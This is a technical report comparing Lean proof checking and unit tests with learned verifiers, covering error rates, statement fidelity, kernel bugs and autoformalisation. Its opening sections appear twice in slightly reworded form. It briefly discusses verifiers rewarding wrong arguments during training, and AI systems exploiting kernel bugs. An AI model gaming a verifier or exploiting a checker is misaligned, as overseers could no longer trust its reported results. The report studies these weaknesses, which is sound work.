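# Learned verifiers for natural-language reasoning where formal proof checking is unavailable

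## What is a verifier, and what makes one formal or learned?

A verifier is any procedure that takes a problem and a proposed solution and accepts, rejects, or scores the solution. A program that checks a filled-in sudoku is a verifier, and so is an examiner with a marking scheme. This report covers two kinds that computers run. A formal checker applies fixed, explicit rules to text in a formal language, which has an unambiguous grammar and meaning. A learned verifier is a neural network trained or prompted to judge reasoning in ordinary language. Formal checkers are much more trustworthy, but most reasoning isn't written in a form they can process. Learned verifiers are used for this reasoning, which includes travel plans, appeals to common sense, and most proofs as mathematicians write them.

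### A small theorem in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant: software in which people (and, increasingly, AI systems) write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks the proofs mechanically. Here is a complete theorem with its proof, adapted from an exercise in the Lean community's *Propositional Logic in Lean*:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ ¬B → ¬B ∧ A :=
  fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
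```

The statement is everything before the `:=`, and the proof is everything after it. `A` and `B` stand for any two propositions, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". In English, the statement is "if A is true and B is false, then B is false and A is true."

To see how a machine can check that second line, it helps to know that Lean treats a statement as a *type* and a proof as an expression of that type, much as a programming language treats 7 as an expression of type "whole number". Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, put the consequence simply: checking a proof is essentially type checking. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So the checker has to work out the type of the function in the second line and compare it with the statement in the first. It goes like this:

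1. The function takes an input `h`, which is by assumption a proof of `A ∧ ¬B`.
2. `And.right` turns a proof of "P and Q" into a proof of Q. Applied to `h`, it gives a proof of `¬B`.
3. `And.left` does the same for the first half, and gives a proof of `A`.
4. `And.intro` joins a proof of P and a proof of Q into a proof of "P and Q". Here it receives `¬B` and then `A`, so the result is a proof of `¬B ∧ A`.
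5. The whole function therefore has type `A ∧ ¬B → ¬B ∧ A`. That is the type in the statement, and Lean accepts the proof.

If the author had written `And.left h` before `And.right h`, step 4 would have produced `A ∧ ¬B`, the types would have differed, and Lean would have rejected the proof. A human reader would excuse the mistake. Lean requires the types to match, though it counts two types as equal when they differ only by unfolding definitions or carrying out a calculation.

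The part of Lean that does this is the kernel, a small program on which trust in every proof depends. People write long proofs using tactics rather than the style above. Tactics are commands that break a goal into simpler goals until none remain, and they can be very complicated programs that search for hours or call a language model. Their complexity doesn't affect the verdict, because a tactic must end by producing an expression in the kernel's own minimal language, which the kernel then checks from scratch. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel's workings, explains that users therefore need not trust tactics at all. The manual of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, describes the same separation under its usual name, the de Bruijn criterion. For the same reason, accepting a kernel-checked proof from an AI system requires no more trust in its author than accepting one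 from a professor.

When the kernel accepts a proof, it certifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms used. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes three as standard and harmless: that propositions which imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and a rule for treating equivalent objects as equal. The theorem above needs none of them. The list also shows whether a proof relies on `sorry`, a placeholder for unfinished parts. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement is the one its author had in mind.

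### A unit test and a learned verifier

A unit test is another formal checker. It runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the answer the programmer expects. For a program that sorts lists, a test might input [3, 1, 2] and check that the output is [1, 2, 3]. The rule is as strict as anything in Lean, but passing shows only that the program gave the right output on the tested inputs. A program that ignores its input and always returns [1, 2, 3] would also pass. In practice, programs with subtler errors pass tests too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that when researchers expanded the tests for a well-known set of programming exercises 80-fold, models' measured success rates fell by up to 29 percent.

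A learned verifier receives a problem and a prose argument, such as "n is even, so n = 2k for some whole number k. Then m × n = 2 × (m × k), so m × n is even." It outputs a score, say 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. To get a verdict, someone has to pick a threshold, and the verifier accepts any argument that scores above it.

Suppose the network gives a score of 0.6 to a second argument: "m × n is even because a multiple of a number always shares that number's properties." The conclusion is true, but the reason is false (3 is prime, and its multiple 6 is not). With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier accepts this argument. A threshold of 0.7 would reject it, but would also reject a sound argument that scored 0.65, perhaps because it was terse or oddly phrased. Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other, and no threshold eliminates both unless every sound argument scores higher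 than every unsound one.

Acceptance by a learned verifier means only that the score was above the threshold. The score has a statistical link to the truth of the conclusion, with no chain of rules connecting them. The only way to measure how strong that link is is to run the verifier on arguments whose correctness is already known and count how often it judges them correctly.

### Two ways to be wrong

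A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct solutions that it rejects. Many papers call these the false positive and false negative rates. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong solution, and complete if it accepts every correct one. Neither property is useful alone, because a verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

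*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports errors made by a verifier built on a language model, which judged whether the reasoning in a solution justified the final answer. The researchers checked by hand 17 cases where this verifier and another model, GPT-5.4, disagreed, and found the verifier wrong in 13. In ten of these, it accepted a solution that skipped an important step. In the other three, it rejected a valid solution, twice because the solution reused a pattern of reasoning it had already spelled out but did not make the analogy explicit. Thirteen errors are too few to give a rate, and since the researchers looked only at disagreements, they would have missed any mistake that both models made. The kernel of a formal proof checker, by contrast, cannot overlook a missing step, because without that step the types do not match.

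A formal checker is sound by design, but it is a program, and programs have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the failure to a missing check on one unusual kind of definition. This let the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. An older version of an independent kernel accepted the same file because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers released a fix one hour after receiving the report. I would not conclude from this that kernels are as unreliable as neural networks.

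## What is a verifier, and what makes one formal or learned?

A verifier is any procedure that takes a problem and a proposed solution and either accepts or rejects the solution or gives it a score. A program that checks a completed sudoku is a verifier, and so is an examiner with a marking scheme. Computers run two main kinds. A formal checker applies fixed, explicit rules to text in a formal language, one whose grammar and meaning are unambiguous. A learned verifier is a neural network trained or prompted to judge reasoning in ordinary language. Formal checkers are much more trustworthy, but most reasoning is not written in a form they can process. Travel plans, appeals to common sense, and most proofs as mathematicians actually write them are examples. People use learned verifiers for this reasoning instead.

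### A small theorem in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant: software in which people (and, increasingly, AI systems) write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks the proofs mechanically. Here is a complete theorem with its proof, a light adaptation of an example in the Lean community's *Propositional Logic in Lean*:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ ¬B → ¬B ∧ A :=
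  fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

Everything before the `:=` is the statement. `A` and `B` stand for any two propositions, and the symbols mean "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). The statement means that if A is true and B is false, then B is false and A is true. Everything after the `:=` is the proof.

To see how a machine can check that second line, it helps to know that Lean treats a statement as a *type* and a proof as an expression of that type, much as a programming language treats 7 as an expression of type "whole number". Checking a proof is then essentially type checking, as Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, point out. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So the checker has to work out the type of the function in the second line and compare it with the statement in the first.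 It goes like this:

1. The function takes an input `h`, which is by assumption a proof of `A ∧ ¬B`.
2. `And.right` turns a proof of "P and Q" into a proof of Q. Applied to `h`, it gives a proof of `¬B`.
3. `And.left` does the same for the first half, and gives a proof of `A`.
4. `And.intro` joins a proof of P and a proof of Q into a proof of "P and Q". Here it receives `¬B` and then `A`, so the result is a proof of `¬B ∧ A`.
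5. The whole function therefore has type `A ∧ ¬B → ¬B ∧ A`. That is the type in the statement, and Lean accepts the proof.

If the author had written `And.left h` before `And.right h`, step 4 would have produced `A ∧ ¬B`, the types would have differed, and Lean would have rejected the proof. A human reader would excuse the slip, but Lean requires the types to be equal. It does count two types as equal when they differ only by unfolding definitions or carrying out a calculation.

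Trust in every Lean proof rests on the kernel, a small core program that makes the final decision to accept or reject it. Hardly anyone writes long proofs in the style above. People use tactics, which are commands that break a goal into simpler goals until none remain. A tactic can be a very complicated program that searches for hours or calls a language model, but it must end by producing an expression in the kernel's own minimal language, which the kernel then checks from scratch. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to how the kernel works, explains that users therefore don't need to trust tactics. The manual of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly known as Coq, describes the same separation under its usual name, the de Bruijn criterion. For the same reason, accepting a proof from an AI system requires no more trust in its author than accepting one from a person.

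By accepting a proof, the kernel certifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms used. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes three as standard and benign: that propositions which imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and a rule for treating equivalent objects as equal. The theorem above needs none of them. The list also shows whether a proof relies on `sorry`, a placeholder for an unfinished part of a proof. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement is the one its author intended.

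### A unit test and a learned verifier

A unit test is also a formal verifier. It runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the answer the programmer expects. A test for a sorting program might use the input [3, 1, 2] and the expected output [1, 2, 3]. The rule is as strict as Lean's, but passing shows only that the program gave the right output on the tested inputs. A program that ignores its input and always returns [1, 2, 3] would also pass. In practice, incorrect programs pass tests in less obvious ways. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that an 80-fold expansion of the tests for HumanEval, a well-known set of programming exercises, lowered models' measured success rates by up to 29 percent.

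A learned verifier receives a problem and a prose argument, such as "n is even, so n = 2k for some whole number k. Then m × n = 2 × (m × k), so m × n is even." It outputs a number, say 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. To turn that number into a verdict, someone has to pick a threshold, and the verifier accepts any argument that scores above it.

Suppose a second argument is "m × n is even because a multiple of a number always shares that number's properties." The conclusion is true but the reason is false, since 3 is prime and its multiple 6 is not. If the network gives this argument 0.6, the verifier accepts it at a threshold of 0.5 and rejects it at 0.7. But a threshold of 0.7 also rejects any good argument that scored 0.65, perhaps because it was terse or oddly phrased. Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other, and no threshold eliminates both unless every correct argument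 scores higher than every wrong one.

When a learned verifier accepts an argument, this certifies only that the argument's score was above the threshold. No chain of rules connects the score to the truth of the conclusion. The link is statistical, and the only way to measure its strength is to run the verifier on arguments that people already know to be right or wrong and count how often its verdicts are correct.

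### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct solutions that it rejects. Many papers call these the false positive and false negative rates. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong solution, and complete if it accepts every correct one. Neither property is enough on its own, because a verifier can be sound by rejecting every solution or complete by accepting every solution.

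*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) used a learned verifier to judge whether the reasoning in a solution justified its final answer. The researchers manually reviewed 17 cases where the verifier and another model, GPT-5.4, disagreed, and found that the verifier was wrong in 13. Ten of these errors were false acceptances of solutions that skipped an important step. A kernel would reject a formal proof with such a gap because the types would not match. The other three errors were false rejections. In two of them, the solution reused a pattern of reasoning several times without spelling out the analogy, which is legitimate in a proof. Thirteen errors are too few to estimate an error rate, and reviewing only disagreements misses any mistakes that both models made.

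A formal checker is sound by design, but the program that implements it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, working with AI assistance, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the failure to a missing check on one unusual kind of definition. Without that check, the kernel accepted a proof of a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. An older version of an independent kernel accepted the same file because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after they received the report, and the false proof has failed ever since. They could do this because the error came from a specific gap in the code, whereas a neural network's false acceptance of a sloppy argument can't be traced to a gap that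 a person could find and close.

Formal checkers look worse on completeness. Lean's kernel will accept any valid formal proof if the machine has enough memory, but Lean returns a syntax error on the English sentences about m × n, as it does on any prose, so its false rejection rate on prose is 100 percent.

### How far to trust an acceptance

Someone who uses a verifier mostly wants to know a thing that neither error rate gives directly: the verifier has accepted this solution, so how likely is the solution to be correct? That depends on how many of the solutions were correct to begin with. Let *p* be the share of correct solutions among all those that come in, *t* the share of correct ones that the verifier accepts (so the false rejection rate is 1 − *t*), and *f* the false acceptance rate. Of all the solutions, the verifier rightly accepts a share *pt* and wrongly accepts a share (1 − *p*)*f*.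 Hence, by Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

A verifier with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05 accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If it checks 1,000 solutions of which 200 are correct (*p* = 0.2), it accepts 180 correct solutions and 40 wrong ones, so about 82% of the solutions it accepts are correct. If it checks 10,000 attempts at a much harder problem, of which only 100 are correct (*p* = 0.01), it accepts 90 correct solutions and 495 wrong ones, so only about 15% of those it accepts are correct. The percentage falls, even though *t* and *f* are the same, because there are now 99 wrong solutions for every correct one instead of four.

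Small values of *p* are not unusual. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI released results in October 2026 on 372 of about 4,000 open mathematical problems it had given to a model. If the model had written a purported proof for every problem, and exactly those 372 had been correct, *p* would have been about 0.09, and about 65% of the proofs our example verifier accepted would have been correct.

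The formula is easier to think with in terms of odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by *t*/*f*, which is 18 in the example. So a low false acceptance rate can buy more than a high rate of accepting correct work. Two pairs of measured rates that Gupta and Joshi collect show how much more:

| Verifier | *t* | *f* | *t*/*f* | Trust at *p* = 0.2 | Trust at *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
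| Worked example | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 82% | 15% |
| A language model judging answers to competition mathematics | 0.838 | 0.336 | 2.5 | 38% | 2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions | 0.608 | 0.020 | 30 | 88% | 23% |

The rates come from different sets of problems, so they can't be used to rank the two models. AceMath-7B-RM rejects almost two in five correct solutions, but its acceptances are far more reliable than the other model's. For 95% of accepted solutions to be correct at *p* = 0.01, with *t* still at 0.9, *f* would have to be about 0.0005, a hundredth of its value in the worked example.

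At the other extreme, if *t* equals *f*, the formula returns *p*, and the verifier's acceptance gives no information about whether an answer is correct. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports a result close to this. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the answers that a language-model verifier accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected. The researchers attribute this to the verifier's lack of relevant knowledge.

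That result also points to a limitation of the formula. The values of *t* and *f* depend on both the verifier and the solutions it is checking, so they change when the solutions do. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong solutions that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the solutions got stronger, which means *f* rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

### Why it matters now

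Models now produce more reasoning than people can read. OpenAI's October release ran to 722 papers. Around 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Three of the papers without any have since been retracted over a sign error. Formal proofs can also be too long to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how the company's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. At one line a second, eight hours a day, a person would need about 450 days to read them. Nobody has to read the proof itself, because Lean's kernel checks every line. The kernel can't check a paper written in prose, so a person or a learned verifier has to. Verifiers are also used to train models. In a now standard method, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a verifier marks each one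 right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the accepted ones more likely. If the verifier accepts a wrong argument, the model becomes more likely to write another like it.

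## Why do proof assistants and tests cover only some kinds of reasoning?

Checking a piece of reasoning formally requires a formal language that can express the claim, a faithful translation of the claim into that language, and enough computing power to run the check. A translation is faithful if it has the same meaning as the original prose. "The sum of two odd numbers is even" easily meets all three requirements. "Lisbon in March would suit your parents" doesn't meet the first, because no formal language defines what suits your parents, and people might reasonably disagree with any definition you wrote.

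### How much mathematics Lean covers

Mathematics is the easiest case. Its concepts already have exact definitions and Lean can express nearly all of them, so for a long time the main obstacle was labour. A proof that uses a concept missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, has to formalise that concept first, and few people had the time. Language models now do most of this work through autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary language into a formal one. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor give a basic set of prompts for it in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, and recommend them for any paper under 150 pages that relies on nothing outside Mathlib. In February and March 2026 they still had to design special workflows to formalise their own papers, but by November they thought such workflows were largely unnecessary.

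Proof assistants have also checked some very large proofs. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems used as a benchmark for proof assistants, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog, had been formalising a more modern proof when Anthropic's model finished one based on an exposition from 1995. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

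OpenAI's October release of 722 papers better shows ordinary coverage. On Xena, Buzzard counts 290 theorems in it that came with Lean code, which would be 40% of the papers, so his rounder figure of 45% looks too high. For about 38 of the 290, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement, but it isn't the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result.

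Excluding those 38 leaves about 252 papers, or 35% of the release, whose main theorem Lean could have certified. The main results of the other 470 or so relied on prose arguments. Buzzard wrote in November that even for many of the 252, nobody had yet done all the checks a reader should want, though he had no reason to expect failures.

### Getting the statement right

First among Buzzard's checks is whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. Lean certifies proofs and leaves the specification, the formal statement of what the proof has to establish, to people. Here is an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, adapted from his post:

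```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In English, the Lean statement is that for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. This resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's ℕ includes 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still processes it without an error, because a false statement can be well-formed. To fix it, the author must add the condition that x, y and z are positive.

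This mistake is fairly harmless. Nobody can prove a false statement, so the author would eventually get stuck and look again. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the author had added the positivity condition but covered only exponents divisible by 4. The statement would then be true, and Lean would accept a proof of it, which could be a short argument that Fermat found in the seventeenth century. Someone who saw only the file name and a message that it had compiled would not know that most of the theorem was missing.

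People can learn to catch subtle errors in formal translations of theorems. Liehr and colleagues taught mathematicians in their field to read Lean with a game in which a language model wrote one correct translation of a theorem and one with a subtle error, and players had to tell them apart. They found that reading Lean is far quicker to learn than writing it. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) bases a general case for formal methods on this difference. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is short, so people can check it and leave the proof to the proof assistant's kernel. He accepts that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

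Statements aren't always short, which complicates this division of labour. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib lacks several of the definitions. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, of which around 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked carefully that the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list, are correct.

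His best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof does rule out some errors. If a typing error had replaced one of the sporadic groups with some other object, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist. But a proof could still exist if an error made the theorem easier to prove, such as a definition of "simple group" that accidentally left out the hard cases.

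### The proof in Lean and the proof on paper

Suppose the statement is right and the kernel accepts a proof of it. The prose argument that the model started from may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give an example that anyone with school algebra can follow. The theorem is that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

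and the "proof" is that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², where both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong: at x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) = 1. The sign claim is wrong as well, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof. The model worked out the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), from which the theorem does follow, and returned a valid Lean proof based on that.

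When a model formalizes a prose proof in Lean, it revises the file until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the file proves the statement, not whether it follows the prose. If the prose argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by proving the theorem another way. An accepted file therefore establishes that the theorem is true, but it is useless for judging whether the original argument is sound.

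Bastounis and colleagues then turn to a much more important case, OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published a paper together with Lean code. One lemma in the paper concerns a smooth function F on a two-dimensional torus, which is a square that wraps around at its edges. N stands for the derivative in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹ reverses it. The lemma bounds the result and its first m derivatives in terms of F and its first m + 4 derivatives:

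$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

The closest theorem in the Lean code has m + 5 where the paper has m + 4.

The difference comes from how each proof sums an infinite series. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. Reversing N multiplies wave k by at most a constant times (1 + |k|), and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|ᵐ more. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, wave k is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. The product of these bounds is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻³, which has a finite sum in two dimensions because 3 is greater than 2. The Lean proof assumes one more derivative, which lowers the power to −4, further than it needs to go.

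The exponents in the paper add up, and its bound here is stronger than the one verified in Lean. Since F is infinitely differentiable, an extra derivative is always available. The two versions also differ in their bound on a pressure term. The Lean bound depends on an additional quantity, and its proof uses a substantially different argument that avoids a theorem the paper cites from elsewhere.

The theorem still stands, because Lean checked a proof that solutions can blow up. Bastounis and colleagues don't dispute this, and they state that they make no claim about whether the prose proof is correct. They dispute that the prose proof matches the one Lean checked, and in at least two places it doesn't. A mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in another paper therefore can't cite the Lean code for it and has to check the prose by hand, as in the calculation above.

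How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from a proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but considers this basically an appeal to authority and an unsatisfying substitute for working through the argument. Mathematicians also read proofs for ideas they can reuse, and a reader of the wrong factorisation would learn a false one. Marking prose proofs as correct because a model had turned them into valid Lean would also put some wrong arguments among a learned verifier's correct examples.

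Translating a whole text into Lean so that every definition and theorem keeps its meaning is even harder than finding a Lean proof of one theorem. In spring 2026 Meta announced a translation of 26 mathematics textbooks into around 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 declarations that Lean had accepted. For one of the books, it reported success on 56% of the target statements. Jack McCarthy wrote on the Lean community's online forum that he could not find a single one without a fatal error, and he put the true figure at 0%. He was judging only that book, but other Lean users had similar complaints. Lean can't check whether a translation is faithful. Meta had checked this mostly with other AI models, and these learned verifiers missed the errors.

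### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also make the much more sweeping claim that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. The halting problem is to write a program that can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists.

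Their argument uses an imaginary textbook. Its author lists all polynomials with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, x₉, and calls them p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. The author then picks a number e, and defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

$$p_e(n, x_1, \ldots, x_9) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x₉. Next comes the definition rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1), and finally the remark that, obviously, (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

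The algebra is trivial, but nₑ may not exist. If the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest n without one, so rₑ has no value and the remark refers to nothing. Bastounis and colleagues hold that no faithful translation exists in this case and that the model should decline to give one. A perfect translator would therefore have to determine, for every e, whether nₑ exists. They prove that no program can do this, even with access to a device that solves the halting problem. More complicated definitions of the same sort lead to even harder questions, without limit.

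The theorem is about the worst case. It shows that every program fails on some values of e, but not how often a translator fails on the papers that mathematicians write, in which authors normally prove that a number exists before they use it. Similarly, no program solves the halting problem in general, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop.

The result also applies only to a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a verdict that none exists. It doesn't cover a translator that may reply "I can't tell whether nₑ exists", or one that writes "suppose that nₑ exists" into the Lean statement as an explicit assumption. Adding the assumption makes the gap visible to the reader, and a good referee would ask the author to do the same, though Bastounis and colleagues might object that it changes the text. The difficulty also has little to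 do with AI, since a human translator would face the same equation.

More usefully, the example shows how Lean can accept a proof even though the translation into Lean is flawed. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so nₑ doesn't exist. A translation that uses Lean's function silently sets nₑ to 0 and rₑ to 1, and Lean accepts the proof of the identity. Catching this error doesn't require solving the halting problem, but it does require knowing that the function returns 0 for an empty set.

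### The cost of the check, and trust in the checker

For most mathematics, the check itself takes little compute. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one recent kernel checks all of Mathlib, 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. The largest AI-written proofs are much harder to check. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof on his own machine, it ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which it compiled. A proof of the General Courtade–Kumar theorem has passed 50 million lines, and people in the Lean community have proposed libraries of over a billion lines.

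Lean's developers advise rechecking important proofs with other, independently written kernels, in the hope that no two will share a bug. De Moura concedes that the current method for this doesn't scale to the largest projects.

An independent checker can also fail, as one did with the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's official kernel failed to inspect an expression that the older version of the other kernel, nanoda, happened to accept. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, compares independent checking to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't start either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through.

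Some evidence against him appeared two days later. De Moura reported in his postmortem that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for more bugs, and had found several. Nanoda caught all of them. Because Selsam was deliberately looking for these bugs, they don't show that a second checker has ever caught a kernel bug that affected a real proof, but they suggest that it usually would.

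Lean's developers now have a kernel, con-leche, that checks Mathlib in 100 seconds and comes with a proof that everything it accepts is consistent, provided that ordinary set theory is. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The assurance is partly circular because Lean's official kernel checked the proof. A bug in the compiler could also undermine con-leche, and a second version in Rust is meant to guard against that. When Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, people turned to con-leche to check it.

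By December 2026, Breitner had not seen any AI system try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked to. A reader with limited time to review an AI-written Lean proof would therefore do better to check the theorem statement than to look for kernel exploits.

### When "false" means "can't be derived"

Outside mathematics, a translation can go wrong even when every word of it is right, because everyday reasoning often follows different rules from Lean's. If a timetable lists no train at 3:15, travellers conclude that there isn't one, because they assume the timetable is complete. Logicians call this closed-world reasoning, in which any claim that can't be derived from the available information counts as false. In Lean, establishing that a claim is false requires a proof of its negation, and a missing entry doesn't supply one.

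Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) ran into this problem in *Conflict-Aware Fusion* when they used Lean to check the labels on a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle has some facts, some rules and several true-or-false questions. A simple program translated 187 questions into Lean. Lean had to accept a proof of the claim if the answer was labelled "true", or a proof of its negation if it was labelled "false".

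| Puzzles | "True" labels that Lean confirmed | "False" labels that Lean confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 of 29 | 12 of 32 |
| With an unnecessary rule removed | 42 of 42 | no such questions |
| With a necessary rule removed | 22 of 22 | 0 of 20 |
| With a contradictory fact added | 12 of 12 | 18 of 30 |
| All | 104 of 105 (99.0%) | 30 of 82 (36.6%) |

An example shows why one row has no confirmed "false" labels. Take the facts "Anne is kind" and "kind people are generous", and the question "Is Anne generous?" The answer is true. Without the rule about kind people, the puzzle's label changes to false, because the conclusion no longer follows. But the remaining fact doesn't imply that Anne is not generous either, so Lean can't prove the statement true or false, and both results are correct under their own system's rules.

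Even 36.6% is too high, because 18 of the 30 "false" labels that Lean confirmed came from puzzles containing a contradiction, and classical logic can prove anything from a contradiction. Without those puzzles, Lean confirmed 12 of 52, or 23%.

Bao and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to add to the Lean version an axiom that turns "not derivable" into "false". The other, which they adopted, is to use Lean only for the "true" answers and, for the "false" ones, a simpler program that applies the rules until it can derive nothing more. Both work for a puzzle, where all the facts and rules are listed. It's much less clear what to do with a news article or a medical history, where a missing fact may be false, unknown or too obvious to mention.

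In Lean, a new assumption never invalidates an old proof, but new information can overturn a conclusion that rests on missing information. For example, a traveller who sees no 3:15 train on the timetable may conclude that none runs, and a notice about an extra 3:15 train would overturn that conclusion. New information can also overturn conclusions drawn from everyday rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly".

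### Could people formalise everything else?

Miranda would object that none of this puts a subject beyond formalization. He thinks most of what people care about, including love, can be expressed mathematically. He is claiming that the structure of what we mean by a relationship can in principle be expressed, not that a formal description could replace one. He also thinks probability theory can accommodate more of human life than people usually assume.

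This claim is hard to refute in principle, and the closed-world puzzles lend it some support, since Lean could have handled them with an extra axiom. But suppose a family wants help planning a holiday. "The trip must cost less than £900" is arithmetic. "Be at the airport by two o'clock" is no harder to check, and researchers in automated planning have formal languages and checkers for constraints like it. "We want a relaxing week" is harder to formalize. Somebody could define a relaxing week as one with at most two early starts and a 90% chance of sunshine, and a checker could then confirm that a plan satisfies the definition. But the family roughly wanted to know whether the week would relax them, and they would still have to decide that themselves.

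Miranda partly anticipates this. He thinks knowing what we want may be the one job we can't hand over to machines, and he describes the remaining human task as asking the right question. That fits mathematics well, because mathematicians mostly agree on what their questions mean. For the holiday, writing the specification is most of the work, and the kernel may have little left to check afterward.

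Formal proof also has to start from premises. Lean can prove that an itinerary works if the museum opens on Mondays, but the opening hours have to come from another source.

### What tests miss

Programs are already in a formal language, so nobody has to translate them before testing them. But tests can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A function that takes two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take around 10²² years. Programmers try a few dozen and hope the program behaves similarly on the rest.

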